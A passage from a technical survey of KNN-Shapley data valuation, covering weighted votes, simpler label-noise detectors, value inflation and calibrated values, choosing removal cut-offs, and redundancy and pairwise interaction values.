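The largest reported improvement over ordinary KNN-Shapley comes from giving nearer neighbours larger votes. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* compares the two on 13 datasets with K = 5 and 10% flipped labels. The exact weighted values, which use hard labels, had a higher AUROC than the unweighted soft-label values on all 13, averaging 0.86 against 0.77. With noisy inputs, they again had a higher AUROC on all 13, averaging 0.78 against 0.59.

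The paper illustrates the likely reason with 50 points from the CPU dataset, five of them mislabelled, and a single validation point. Of the ten nearby training points whose labels differed from the validation point's, the two nearest were mislabelled and the other eight were correct examples of the other class. Unweighted KNN-Shapley gave all ten almost the same negative value, but the weighted version gave the two mislabelled points much lower values than the rest. Weighting by distance helps because a correct example of another class is usually somewhat farther away than a mislabelled example of the same class. This may also explain why weighted values are less sensitive to a large K, which brings in more distant neighbours of other classes.

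The size of the improvement is doubtful, because the unweighted scores conflict with those in the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues. Both papers give 2,000 as the size of the datasets below, and both flip 10% of the labels:

| Dataset | Unweighted, 2023 | Unweighted, 2024 | Weighted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2DPlanes | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.884 |
| Phoneme | 0.873 | 0.707 | 0.773 |
| Fraud | 0.967 | 0.556 | 0.751 |
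| Creditcard | 0.646 | 0.698 | 0.842 |
| Pol | 0.928 | 0.907 | 1.000 |

The two papers share eight two-class datasets. On four of them, the unweighted values in the 2023 paper did better than the weighted values in the 2024 paper. The two scores for Fraud are especially far apart. Wang and Jia's F1 of 0.775 supports the higher one, because an F1 that high with the lowest 10% flagged implies an AUROC of at least 0.75.

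A probable explanation is that the 2024 scores come from 50 training points, like the paper's illustration, and not from 2,000. For the eleven tabular and image datasets, the two comparisons contain 88 AUROCs, and 85 of them are multiples of 1/225 after rounding. The other three are multiples of 1/450, which a tie would produce. An AUROC based on 5 bad points and 45 good ones can take only such values, because it is calculated from 5 × 45 = 225 pairs. With 200 bad points and 1,800 good ones, there would be 360,000 pairs and no such pattern.

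With only five bad points, moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC by 0.2, so a difference like 0.751 against 0.556 on a single dataset is weak evidence. The consistent direction of the difference across 13 datasets is more convincing and suggests that weighting helps when the training set is very small.

Lyu and Peng found almost no benefit in regression with 150 training points. Weighted votes raised the average AUROC by 0.003 with K = 5 and by 0.010 with K = 10. For a training set of thousands of points, it makes sense to start with unweighted values and try weighted ones if the lowest-ranked points are mostly correctly labelled examples of other classes.

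Wang, Mittal and Jia also compared exact weighted values with Monte Carlo estimates for K = 2. The exact values did better on ten of the 13 datasets, worse on two and equally well on one. This seems to contradict the equivalence in regression, but they ran the sampler only once, probably on equally few points.

The rule for choosing which neighbours vote seems less important. Wang and colleagues tested threshold KNN, in which every training point within a fixed distance votes. For detecting flipped labels, its AUROC was within 0.06 of ordinary KNN-Shapley's on all 13 datasets. For noisy inputs the differences were larger, and each method did better on some datasets. Threshold KNN scored 0.841 on Apsfail, compared with 0.666 for KNN-Shapley, but 0.613 on MNIST, compared with 0.815.

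### Simpler methods

KNN-Shapley measures how each training point's vote affects the predictions for other examples. One can also check whether the other training points predict that point's label. This check needs no separate validation set.

Dennis Wilson's edited nearest neighbour rule, from 1972, is the simplest way to find mislabelled points. It deletes every training point whose label disagrees with the majority of its K nearest neighbours in the training set. Suppose there are 2,000 training points in two well-separated classes, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. With K = 3, the probability that at least two of a point's three neighbours have a wrong label is 0.028. The rule therefore catches about 194 of the 200 wrong labels and wrongly deletes about 50 correctly labelled points, for an F1 of 0.87. With K = 5, F1 rises to 0.96.

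The calculation assumes ideal conditions, and real classes overlap. But it shows that randomly flipped labels are easy to find when classes are well separated, so a high score for KNN-Shapley on such data doesn't show that the Shapley value was necessary. The practical advantage of KNN-Shapley over Wilson's rule is that it ranks points more finely. Wilson's rule gives only a yes or no, and the number of disagreeing neighbours takes only K + 1 values, so neither helps much when someone has time to inspect only 100 points out of 100,000.

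Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. It splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. For each class, it averages the probabilities the model gives that class across the examples labelled with it, and uses this average as the class's threshold. If the threshold for "fish" is 0.7 and a photo labelled "dog" gets a probability of 0.75 for "fish", the method counts it as a likely fish. Each class has its own threshold because a model may generally give higher probabilities to some classes than to others. The classifier can be the target model itself, so the method doesn't need a KNN proxy.

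Data-OOB, which Kwon and Zou introduced in 2023, trains models on bootstrap samples of the training set. Each sample contains as many points as the training set but is drawn with replacement, so it leaves out about 37% of the training points. Each model then predicts the labels of the points its sample left out. A training point's score is the average quality of these predictions for it, so a point whose label contradicts those of similar points gets a low score.

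Lyu and Peng included Data-OOB in their test with shifted targets. They used 100 bootstrap samples of a KNN regressor, so each point got about 37 predictions. With K = 5 the average AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Data-OOB | 0.984 |
| Monte Carlo Shapley, weighted KNN | 0.960 |
| Exact Shapley, weighted KNN | 0.959 |
| Exact Shapley, unweighted KNN | 0.956 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.644 |
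| Random scores | 0.505 |

Data-OOB did better than the exact Shapley values on all eight datasets and for every K tested. The difference was largest on Concrete, where Data-OOB scored 0.985 and the Shapley values scored 0.928. Data-OOB probably did better because it compares a point's target directly with predictions from similar points, whereas a Shapley value reflects the same disagreement only through nearby validation points. The test covered only small regression datasets and did not include Wilson's rule or confident learning. But when errors are random and clean validation examples are scarce, Data-OOB looks like the better first choice.

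Leave-one-out did better than it had with logistic regression but still poorly, because it can't detect a shifted target if the point is never among the nearest neighbours that the full model uses for a prediction.

### Systematic errors, rare examples and poisoning

When people mislabel data, they confuse things that look alike, whereas a random flip in a ten-class dataset usually relabels a dog as something quite different, such as a ship or a truck. In the earlier example, labelling a dog photo "fish" lowered its value by 0.049. If we replace the fish with cats and the photo is 30th nearest to both cats, labelling it "cat" lowers its value by only 0.033, because the wrong label helps classify the validation cats and this offsets part of the harm.

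Repeated mistakes are even harder to find. Suppose someone has labelled every husky in a training set of 10,000 photos "wolf", and K = 5. The 100 photos nearest to a correctly labelled validation husky are all mislabelled huskies, and half of the labels farther out match the validation label. Each of the 100 photos then gets a value of −0.005 for that validation photo. A lone mislabelled photo at rank 10 would get −0.09 if 90% of the labels farther out matched. The huskies are penalised less because each one mostly displaces another husky with the same wrong label.

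KNN-Shapley has an advantage over the simpler methods when the same labelling error repeats, such as when many huskies are labelled as wolves. Wilson's rule keeps a mislabelled husky because its neighbours are all labelled as wolves too, and the models behind confident learning and Data-OOB learn the same mistake from the rest of the data. KNN-Shapley can still detect the error because the validation labels come from outside the training set, but only if the validation set contains huskies labelled by someone other than the original labeller. The errors in the standard test don't repeat in this way, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of an independent validation set.

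A rare example with a correct label can look like an error. For example, a training set might contain a few photos of a dog breed that resembles a fox, while the validation set has several foxes but no dog of that breed. The photos rank high among the foxes' neighbours, where the label "dog" counts as wrong, and low among the other dogs' neighbours, where it counts as right. A fox mislabelled "dog" would get the same values. Averaging over validation points normally lets a correct example offset the value it loses near other classes with the value it gains near its own, but these photos have no validation points of their own class nearby. Weighted votes don't help either, because the photos are close to the foxes. Only a person looking at the photos can tell the two cases apart, and deleting such photos automatically would remove the examples the model most needs for that breed.

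Jia and colleagues report that in their earlier work, noisy images tended to have lower Shapley values than clear ones. But blurry training photos may be useful if the model's users will upload blurry photos. In that case, the validation set has to include blurry photos too, or the engineer may delete useful training photos because their values are low.

An attacker can add poisoned data to the training set to make a model misbehave. If the attacker mislabels ordinary examples, their values fall as they would for any other labelling error. But many attacks target a few chosen inputs and leave the model's general performance intact. For example, an attacker might add strange images with a chosen label so that the model later gives that label to similar images. If no validation image looks like them, they rank far from every validation point and get values close to zero, like many harmless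 examples. This happened to the watermark images in *Scalability vs. Utility*. Against such attacks, it is more promising to look for training points that are unusually isolated, or whose values are close to zero for every validation point, than to inspect the most negative values.

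## Deciding which low-valued points to remove

Ranking training points by value puts the most suspicious ones at the bottom but doesn't set a cutoff for removal. Zero is the natural cutoff, since a negative value suggests that a point makes the model worse. The shapiq tutorial tests this rule on a training set of 75 points from two well-separated classes, with seven labels flipped. It averages each point's KNN-Shapley value over 25 validation points, and the points that fall below zero match the flipped ones almost exactly.

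Cleanlab's issue finder applies the same rule, flagging every point with a score below 0.5, or below zero on the original scale. In a 2023 version of the code, this rule can never flag anything, because the values are computed as if the K nearest points were the whole training set. All K then vote in every subset they join, so a point with the right label adds 1/K, a point with the wrong label adds zero, and no average is negative. Under the original utility, a point with the wrong label gets a negative value only by displacing one with the right label, so the calculation has to include points beyond the K nearest.

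### Value inflation

According to *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, zero is usually too low a cut-off, because many points with positive values are harmful too. The paper calls this value inflation.

Its main example uses 10,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The researchers computed KNN-Shapley values, sorted the sentences by value and cut the list into 20 bins of 500. They then removed each bin in turn, with the other 19 in place, and measured the accuracy of KNN. A bin is harmful if accuracy rises without it. The harmful bins extended far above zero, and removing them all together gave a large gain:

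| Training points removed | Points left | KNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.727 |
| The 1,452 with negative values | 8,548 | 0.816 |
| Those and 4,548 with positive values | 4,000 | 0.898 |

A comparison across nine datasets grouped the training points by value into 100 bins. The true threshold between harmful and helpful points was taken to be the value at the first pair of neighbouring bins, counting from the lowest, where removing either bin lowered accuracy. On average, 56% of the harmful points had values above zero.

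The result depends on bin size. On SST-2, 76% of the harmful points were above zero with 20 bins, but 56% with 100. A small bin changes few predictions, so chance alone can produce two neighbouring bins that seem helpful.

### How much the smallest subsets explain

The researchers attribute the problem to subsets with very few points. These subsets alone determine the recursion's starting value, which carries over into the value of every nearer point. The researchers argue that such subsets shouldn't affect the values because nobody would train on so few examples.

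Subsets of fewer than K points explain only part of the inflation. As in the calculation of the farthest point's value, they add exactly $c_i/N$ to the value of any point $i$. With 10,000 training points and two classes of similar size, that averages about 0.00005, compared with an estimated threshold of 0.000137 for SST-2. With balanced classes, the corrected utility lowers every value by as much as leaving these subsets out would, but 42% of harmful points across the nine datasets still had values above zero.

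The rest seems to come from subsets that are larger but still contain only a small part of the data. Suppose K = 5 and there are 1,000 training points and 21 validation points. One training point is 5th nearest to a single validation point, where its label is wrong, and 50th nearest to the other 20, where its label is right. Suppose also that half of the labels farther out are right. The explicit formula gives the training point a value of −0.0995 for the first validation point and 0.0105 for each of the others, an average of about +0.005. But in the full classifier, the point votes only on the first validation point, where its label is wrong. It votes on the other 20 mainly in subsets of fewer than about 100 points, where most of the 49 nearer training points are missing.

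### The calibrated recursion

The proposed remedy, calibrated KNN-Shapley, gives a value of zero to the $T$ training points farthest from each validation point and starts the recursion at the next one. The recommended setting is $T = N - 2K$, which gives

$$\phi_i = 0 \;\text{ for } i > 2K, \qquad \phi_{2K} = \frac{c_{2K}}{2K}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{\max(K,i)} \;\text{ for } i < 2K$$

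This is the truncated recursion used for very large training sets, with $K^* = 2K$ and a starting value of $c_{K^*}/K^*$. The calibrated values are therefore the exact Shapley values of a game in which only the $2K$ nearest points take part. In the example above, the training point now gets −0.05 for the validation point it harms and 0 for the other 20, so its average is negative.

The researchers describe the method differently, saying that it counts a point's marginal contribution only for subsets of at least $T$ points, which would give quite different values. With 10,000 training points and K = 10, $T$ is 9,980, so the average would cover only subsets missing at most 20 points. Such a subset nearly always contains all ten nearest neighbours, so the result would be almost the same as leave-one-out. The published recursion instead averages over subsets of the 20 nearest points, from the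 empty set upwards. Half of the weight goes to subsets with fewer than K points, so the recursion gives small subsets more weight than the original method does.

One way to bring the description and the recursion closer together is to keep the $N - 2K$ distant points permanently in the training set and average over subsets of the $2K$ nearest. Every subset then has at least $T$ points, and the steps of the recursion stay the same, but the starting value becomes $(c_{2K} - m)/2K$, where $m$ is the share of right labels at ranks $2K+1$ to $3K$. The published version uses 0 in place of $m$, as if the labels at those ranks were always wrong, which raises the values of the $2K$ nearest points by $m/2K$.

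The results for other settings of $T$ also suggest that the benefit comes from looking only at near neighbours. If tiny subsets were the whole problem, a minimum size of half the training set would be ample. These are the averages over the nine datasets with K = 10:

| Points in the recursion | Harmful points with values above zero | Accuracy after removing negative points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 0.865 |
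| Nearest half | 40% | 0.863 |
| Nearest 5% | 28% | 0.872 |
| Nearest 20 | 10% | 0.896 |

With no removal, the average accuracy was 0.829.

Calibrated values add up to the same total as ordinary ones, because the $2K$ nearest points include all K voters. Calibration moves credit from distant points to near ones, which changes the ranking as well as the signs. When the researchers removed the lowest 30% of points under each method, average accuracy was 0.898 with calibrated values and 0.864 with ordinary ones. Removing a fixed 30% did slightly better than using zero as the threshold for calibrated values, so zero is not necessarily the best cutoff even after calibration.

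In later work, Local Shapley restricts the game to a support set in the same way, and Yang and colleagues prove that symmetry, additivity and the null player property still hold. Zhang and colleagues also think that the Shapley value puts too much weight on extreme subset sizes, and they use the Banzhaf value instead. The Banzhaf value has a similar reach to the calibrated recursion, because the K voters in a typical random subset mostly come from around the nearest $2K$ points. Unlike the calibrated recursion, it gives almost no weight to small subsets. But their experiments test the ranking and don't show whether zero is a good cut-off.

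### Which data measured the gain

The reported accuracies probably come from the same validation points used to compute the values. The inflation paper gives the validation set as a tenth of the size of the training set. For the three datasets of 50,000 images, every KNN accuracy is a multiple of 0.0002, as it would be with 5,000 validation images. For the three datasets of 2,000 points, every KNN accuracy is a multiple of 0.005, as it would be with 200 validation points. A separate test set of the same size would produce the same pattern, but the paper doesn't describe one.

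If the same validation points are used to value the training points and to test the effect of removing some of them, a useless deletion can appear to improve accuracy greatly. Suppose the labels are random coin tosses, so no classifier can beat 50% on new data, and each training point is among the 20 nearest to only one validation point. With K = 10, the calibrated value is then negative for most training points whose label differs from that validation point's label, and positive for all whose label matches. After the points with negative values are removed, KNN classifies nearly every validation point correctly, but its accuracy on new data is still 50%.

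The experiments were fairly close to this extreme. With K = 10 and one validation point for every ten training points, the average training point is among the 20 nearest to only two validation points. The labels of one or two validation points can therefore determine whether it is kept, and those labels then help to measure the improvement. Each ordinary KNN-Shapley value depends on the whole validation set, so this reuse of labels probably inflates the measured improvement more for the calibrated method.

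It also affects the share of harmful points misidentified. A bin counts as harmful if removing it improves results on the validation points, and removing 1% of the data is close to removing each of those points alone. A more local score, closer to leave-one-out, should therefore better predict the effect of removing a bin, whether or not its points are harmful in general.

Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. On the Wind dataset, removing the points with negative ordinary KNN-Shapley values raised accuracy from 0.870 to 0.875, which is one more correct prediction on 200 validation points. On SST-2, the figure of 0.898 is the same to four digits for removing 6,000 points by ordinary value and for removing all points with negative calibrated values, so one may have been copied from the other.

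Kersbergen, Sprangers and colleagues (2025) tested the zero threshold more cleanly in *Scalable Data Debugging for Neighborhood-based Recommendation with Data Shapley Values*. They valued the browsing sessions that a nearest-neighbour recommender uses to predict an online shopper's next click. They trained on earlier sessions and randomly split the later ones in half, using one half to compute the values and the other to measure the results. On five datasets, removing sessions with negative values, lowest first, improved the recommendations more than removing sessions by leave-one-out value, by session length or at random.

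Removing sessions with negative values brought modest gains, at most about 0.015 on a score from 0 to 1 that depends on how high the next item ranks in the recommendations. Removing the most valuable sessions lowered the score by up to 0.06. So deleting points with negative values can help on new data, but this experiment doesn't show that deleting thousands of points with positive values would.

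The zero threshold is less reliable when KNN is a proxy for another model. In the inflation paper, removing the points that had negative values under ordinary KNN-Shapley lowered the accuracy of a support vector machine on the Pol dataset from 0.965 to 0.865. Removing the points with negative calibrated values lowered it only to 0.960. Even the ranking of points may not transfer to the other model. *Losing is for Cherishing* (2025) reports that, in a test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos, removing the highest-valued data had nearly the same effect on the retrained model as removing the lowest-valued data.

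Shen and colleagues found a drop in positive values when the validation inputs were noisy, so a rule that deletes every point valued below zero deletes more of the training set in that case.

### Why a group's effect isn't the sum of its values

A value describes one point's average contribution, while a cut-off removes many points at once. For a KNN classifier, the effect of removing a group $G$ on one validation point is easy to write down:

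$$v(D \setminus G) - v(D) = \frac{1}{K}\left[\,\sum_{j \in \text{new voters}} c_j - \sum_{j \in \text{lost voters}} c_j\,\right]$$

The lost voters are the members of $G$ among the K nearest points. The new voters are the nearest points outside $G$ that take their places, so which points become new voters depends on the whole group.

In the earlier example with K = 2 and the labels right, wrong, right and wrong, removing point 2 makes point 3 one of the two nearest neighbours and raises the utility from 1/2 to 1. Removing point 3 alone changes nothing. Removing both brings in point 4, which is wrong, so the utility stays at 1/2. Adding the two points' values does not predict this result. Their Shapley values add up to 1/6, which would suggest a loss of 1/6, and their leave-one-out values suggest a gain of 1/2.

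Whether a value is inflated also depends on how many points we delete. A point at rank 50 has no vote while the 49 nearer points are present, so its value looks too high if we delete only that point. If we delete more than half of the training set, it may become one of the K nearest, and the credit it gets from small subsets then becomes relevant, so no single threshold can be right for both light and heavy pruning.

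The problem also arises outside KNN. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that picking a group by individual influence scores can fail even in linear regression, partly because the effects don't add up. They find that adaptive methods, which update the scores during selection, can do better. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) instead adds a term for each pair of examples, since near-duplicates otherwise get credit twice for the same information.

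A removal curve, which plots accuracy against the share of training data removed, directly shows the combined effect of removing points. In *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) removed CIFAR-10 training points in order of Banzhaf value, lowest first, using estimates from either 1,000 or 10,000 trained models. Both versions beat random removal until about half of the data was gone. Although its estimates should have been more accurate, the version with 10,000 models then fell far below random removal, a drop that a test stopping at 30% would have missed.

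### Choosing the cut-off

It is safer to choose the cut-off from a removal curve than from the sign of the values:

1. Divide the labelled examples outside the training set into three parts: one for computing the values, one for choosing the cut-off and one for the final test. Keep related examples, such as photos of the same object, in the same part.
2. Compute the values on the first part and sort the training points from lowest to highest. Try both ordinary and calibrated values, since the better ranking may depend on how much data has to go.
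3. Remove the lowest 5% of points, refit the target model and measure its accuracy on the second part. Continue in steps of 5%, and include the model with nothing removed.
4. Draw a second curve for random removal of the same number of points from each class. This shows how much of any change comes from the smaller training set or a different class balance.
5. Repeat the process with new random splits and compare the curves within each repetition. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) uses 5% steps with refitting and calculates uncertainty over repetitions. The points along one curve can't serve as independent repetitions because they share most of their training data.
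6. Choose the smallest removal whose accuracy is about as good as the best on the curve. If no removal clearly beats keeping everything, keep everything.
7. Measure the chosen model once on the third part. The second part gives a slightly optimistic result because it helped to choose the cut-off.

When the target model is a KNN classifier, the curve takes almost no computation to produce. For each example in the second part, the program sorts the training points by distance once. At each cut-off, it goes down that list, skips the removed points and stops once it has found K remaining points.

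When removing many points, recomputing the values after each batch of deletions is worthwhile. In the inflation paper's experiment, where data arrived in ten batches, some training points had positive values at first but negative values later, as the data around them changed. Deletions also change a point's surroundings, so a harmful point may become useful once its neighbours are gone.

If there are too few labelled examples for three parts, the values can be computed from cross-validation error within the training data, as *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* proposes. This leaves the examples outside the training set for choosing the cut-off and for the final test.

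## Redundant points and choosing a smaller training set

A training set with no harmful points can still be larger than necessary. A smaller set costs less to buy and label, takes less compute to train on, and makes a KNN classifier's predictions faster. But whether a point is redundant depends on which other points are kept, and a single value per point can't capture that dependence.

Suppose K = 1 and ten training points all have the right label for the only validation point. Any one of them gives a perfect prediction by itself, so they share a utility of 1 equally and each has a Shapley value of 1/10. Each has a leave-one-out value of 0. We can delete any nine of them without loss, even though the Shapley values of those nine add up to 0.9. The leave-one-out values of all ten add up to 0, but deleting all ten would reduce the utility from 1 to 0.

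Now suppose that the ten training points come from ten different classes, and each has one validation point of its own class right next to it. Deleting any training point then lowers accuracy by a tenth, because no other point has the right label for its validation point. Every Shapley value is again 1/10. The values alone therefore can't distinguish a training set that could shrink to one point from one that needs all ten.

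### Picking the highest-valued points

Redundancy can also make the highest-valued points a poor choice. Let K = 1, and let the training set be two neighbouring points of class a, called A1 and A2, and one distant point of class b, called B1. Three validation points of class a lie near A1 and A2, and one of class b lies near B1. A1 and A2 share the credit for three quarters of the validation set, so each has a value of 0.375. B1 gets all the credit for the remaining quarter, 0.25. If we can keep only two points, the values favour the wrong pair:

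| Points kept | Sum of their values | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A1 and B1 | 0.625 | 1 |

Leave-one-out does better here, since it gives B1 a value of 0.25 and the other two points 0. But if B1 also had a copy, all four leave-one-out values would be 0.

Brajovic and colleagues derive a general formula for data that fall into clusters, where one point from a cluster is enough to classify everything near it. If cluster $k$ has $n_k$ training points and contributes $u_k$ to the utility, each of its points has a Shapley value of $u_k/n_k$ and a Banzhaf value of $u_k/2^{n_k-1}$. When all clusters contribute equally, the points in the largest cluster have the lowest values. Removing points in order of value, lowest first, therefore removes the entire largest cluster before any point from another cluster.

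Their example has eight training points in clusters of 3, 2, 2 and 1. If each cluster contributes 1/4 to the utility, split equally among its points, then each point in those clusters is worth 1/12, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4 respectively. Removing the three lowest-valued points deletes the whole first cluster and lowers the utility to 3/4 with five points left, although four points, one from each cluster, would keep it at 1. Brajovic and colleagues see the same effect in their CIFAR-10 test, where removal by Banzhaf values estimated from 10,000 models eventually performed far worse than random removal, although removal by values from 1,000 models performed slightly better than random.

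Recomputing the values after each deletion solves the problem in this example. Once one of the three points in the largest cluster is deleted, the value of each of the other two rises from 1/12 to 1/8, and the process eventually leaves one point per cluster. KNN values are quick to recompute. But recomputing doesn't help with A1, A2 and B1, because B1 has the lowest value from the start and is deleted first.

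### What a list of values can't tell

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove a limit on using Shapley values to decide which of two training subsets, $S_1$ or $S_2$, would give the better model. Any rule based on the Shapley values of all the training points has a worst-case probability of being right when $S_1$ is at least as good, and another when $S_2$ is better. If the utility can be any function, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, the total for a coin toss.

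The reason is that the Shapley value compresses a great deal of information. A utility for 20 training points consists of more than a million scores, one for each non-empty subset, and the Shapley values reduce them to 20 numbers. Many utilities therefore have the same values. For a given list of values and two subsets, Wang and colleagues construct one utility that favours the first subset and another that favours the second. (The full set and the empty set are an exception, because the values add up to the difference between them.)

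They illustrate this with three data owners and a validation set drawn equally from three sources. In the first case, each owner has data from a different source, so any two owners together score 2/3. In the second, owners 1 and 2 both have data from the first two sources, and owner 3 has data from the last. Owners 1 and 2 together still score 2/3, but owners 1 and 3 together score 1. Each owner's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases.

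Restricting the utility to KNN doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a KNN classifier can produce both of these games. With K = 1, three training points of different classes, each next to its own validation point, produce the first game. Removing one of the three class-a validation points from the example with A1, A2 and B1 produces the second.

The theorem covers the worst case over all possible utility functions, including many that no learning algorithm would produce, so it doesn't predict that selection by value will perform like random selection on a particular dataset. It also assumes that the values are the only information available. With KNN, one can score any subset directly by searching it for the nearest neighbours, instead of inferring its utility from the values.

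### When the highest-valued points are the best choice

Wang and colleagues also describe a class of utilities for which selection by Shapley value is optimal at every size. They call them monotonically transformed modular functions:

$$v(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)$$

Each training point has a fixed weight $w_i$, and $f$ is any non-decreasing function. Replacing a point with one of greater weight can't lower the utility of any subset, so the point with the greater weight has at least as high a Shapley value. The highest-valued points are therefore the ones with the greatest weights, and no other subset of the same size has higher utility.

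Some classifiers have this form for a single validation point. In a two-class kernel classifier, for example, each training point casts a vote weighted by its similarity to the validation point, and the prediction is right if the votes for the right label total at least as much as the votes against it. But a training point's weight differs between validation points, and the average over several of them usually no longer has this form. For example, A2 alone scores more than B1 alone, but adding B1 to A1 scores more than adding A2 to A1. The first comparison requires A2 to have the greater weight, and the second requires B1 to have it.

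Selection by value also works when the main problem is bad data. Suppose a dataset has $k$ clean points and some bad ones, and replacing a bad point with a clean one never lowers the utility of any subset. Wang and colleagues prove that the $k$ highest-valued points are then the best training set of that size. This result supports removing low-valued points from a dataset with many wrong labels, but it doesn't provide a way to shrink the clean part further.

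Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, give a guarantee that weakens as redundancy grows. They assume that adding a point never lowers the utility and that a point adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one it contains. They then measure redundancy by the curvature

$$c = 1 - \min_i \frac{v(D) - v(D\setminus\{i\})}{v(\{i\})}$$

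which compares what each point adds to all the others with what it achieves alone. The $k$ points with the highest Shapley, Banzhaf or leave-one-out values have a utility of at least $(1-c)^2$ times that of the best $k$ points. One factor of $1-c$ appears because a point's value can be that much lower than what it achieves alone, and the other because the chosen points can overlap. If every point keeps at least 80% of its solo contribution, the guarantee is 64% of the optimum. In the example with ten interchangeable points, $c$ is 1 and the guarantee is worthless.

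### Tests on clean and noisy data

Experiments by Wang and colleagues match this theory. They flipped different shares of the labels in several datasets and estimated Shapley values for logistic regression from 40,000 scored subsets. For each subset size, they compared the highest-valued points with 50,000 random subsets. On clean data, the highest-valued points did at best slightly better than the average random subset, sometimes worse, and far worse than the best one. When many labels were wrong, the highest-valued points came close to the best random subset or beat it. Wang and colleagues scored the subsets on the same validation points they used to compute the values. This should favour selection by value, so its failure on clean data is more convincing.

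Wang and colleagues also propose a test of whether selection by value is likely to work. It fits a monotonically transformed modular function to the scores of random subsets and checks how well the function predicts the scores of other subsets. Across 200 noisy versions of each dataset, selection by value worked well when the fit was good, but its quality was hard to predict when the fit was poor. They are less sure that the size of the fitting error is comparable between datasets from different fields.

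Results from 2025 and 2026 are similarly mixed. In *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*, a 2025 paper about buying noisy data, Shapley selection reached a target accuracy of 69.6% with as little as 10% of the records, while random selection needed almost all of them. The simulated buyer first had to collect noisy versions of every record to estimate the values, so the saving came only afterwards. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), removing the 20% of texts with the lowest values before training DistilGPT2, a small language model, gave a lower validation loss than removing a random 20%.

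Chi and colleagues measured how far selection by value falls short of the optimum. They used dynamic programming to find the order of adding points that gives the highest average score over all training set sizes. On eight datasets, the best of nine existing methods scored 8% to 24% below that optimum. On one dataset, the best existing method was random selection.

*Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (2025) reports a more severe failure. It values recorded runs used to train a controller by reinforcement learning, where a higher return is better. With all the data, the return was about −16,000. Removing a random 20% of the runs lowered it to −37,000, but removing the 20% with the lowest Shapley values lowered it to −222,000. Training on only the bottom 30% was unstable and gave about −200,000, so the low-valued runs were also bad training data by themselves.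 The paper attributes this to the Shapley value averaging over subsets of every size, since a run can do harm in a small training set and still be useful alongside most of the others.

### Interaction values

Computing a value for each pair of training points recovers some of the information that single values lose. Belaid, ElMekki and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Data Shapley Interaction Calculation from O(2n) to O(tn2) for KNN models*, do this with the Shapley-Taylor interaction index:

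$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[\,v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\,\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the value the two points add jointly minus the sum of the values they add separately. It is negative when the points are redundant and positive when each makes the other more useful. Every point has a main term, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, which is the value it adds alone. A point's Shapley value equals its main term plus half the sum of its interactions.

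This separates the two training sets in which every point had a value of 1/10. Each of the ten interchangeable points has a main term of 1 and an interaction of −0.2 with each of the other nine. Half of each interaction counts towards a point's value, so the value is 1 − 0.9 = 1/10. Each of the ten points from different classes has a main term of 1/10 and no interactions. In the other example, the main terms are 0.75 for A1, 0.75 for A2 and 0.25 for B1. A1 and A2 have an interaction of −0.75, and B1 has none with either of them. Adding main terms and interactions gives the correct utilities, 0.75 for A1 with A2 and 1 for A1 with B1.

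Belaid and colleagues' algorithm, STI-KNN, calculates the interactions exactly for the original utility. For one validation point, with the training points sorted by distance, the interaction of two points depends only on the farther one. If $\psi_j$ is the interaction of point $j$ with any nearer point, then

$$\psi_N = -\frac{2(N-K)}{N(N-1)}\cdot\frac{c_N}{K}, \qquad \psi_{j-1} = \psi_j + \frac{2(j-K-1)}{(j-2)(j-1)}\cdot\frac{c_j - c_{j-1}}{K} \;\text{ for } j > K+1$$

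and $\psi_{j-1} = \psi_j$ for smaller $j$. As in the recursion for single values, the calculation starts at the far end and moves inwards. Filling in a table of all pairs takes $O(N^2)$ time per validation point, or $O(tN^2)$ for $t$ of them. (One of the paper's worked examples has a sign error and gives an interaction of 1/6. The correct answer, which the algorithm also gives, is 0.)

A single validation point gives only the order of the training points by their distance from it, so its interactions can't show whether two training points are close to each other. Averaging over many validation points shows more of the structure. Belaid and colleagues tested the method on 600 points that form two concentric circles, one for each class. Pairs from the same class had clearly negative interactions, and pairs from different classes had almost none. Removing many points from one class strengthened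 the interactions between its remaining points. Mislabelled points had interactions like those of the opposite class, so the table can also help to find wrong labels. The choice of K hardly mattered, since the tables for any two values of K from 3 to 20 had a correlation above 0.99 on all 16 datasets tested.

A single pair's interaction can understate redundancy. With K = 1, each pair in a group of $m$ interchangeable points has an interaction of −2/m, which is −1 for two duplicates but only −0.002 in a group of 1,000, where nearly every point is superfluous. The sum of a point's interactions is a better sign of redundancy than any single one. Adding up main terms and interactions can also badly overestimate a subset's utility. For two of the ten interchangeable points, it gives 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8, although their true utility is 1.

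The original utility also doesn't capture redundancy among small numbers of points. If K = 5 and the training set is five identical points with the right label, each point adds 1/5 to the utility no matter when it is added, so all their interactions are 0, even though in practice any one of them alone would give the same predictions.

The table has $N^2$ entries, so memory limits the size of the training set. If the aim is only to find copies, comparing the inputs or their embeddings is simpler. Interactions are more useful for finding points that have the same effect on the classifier but don't look alike.

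### Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule

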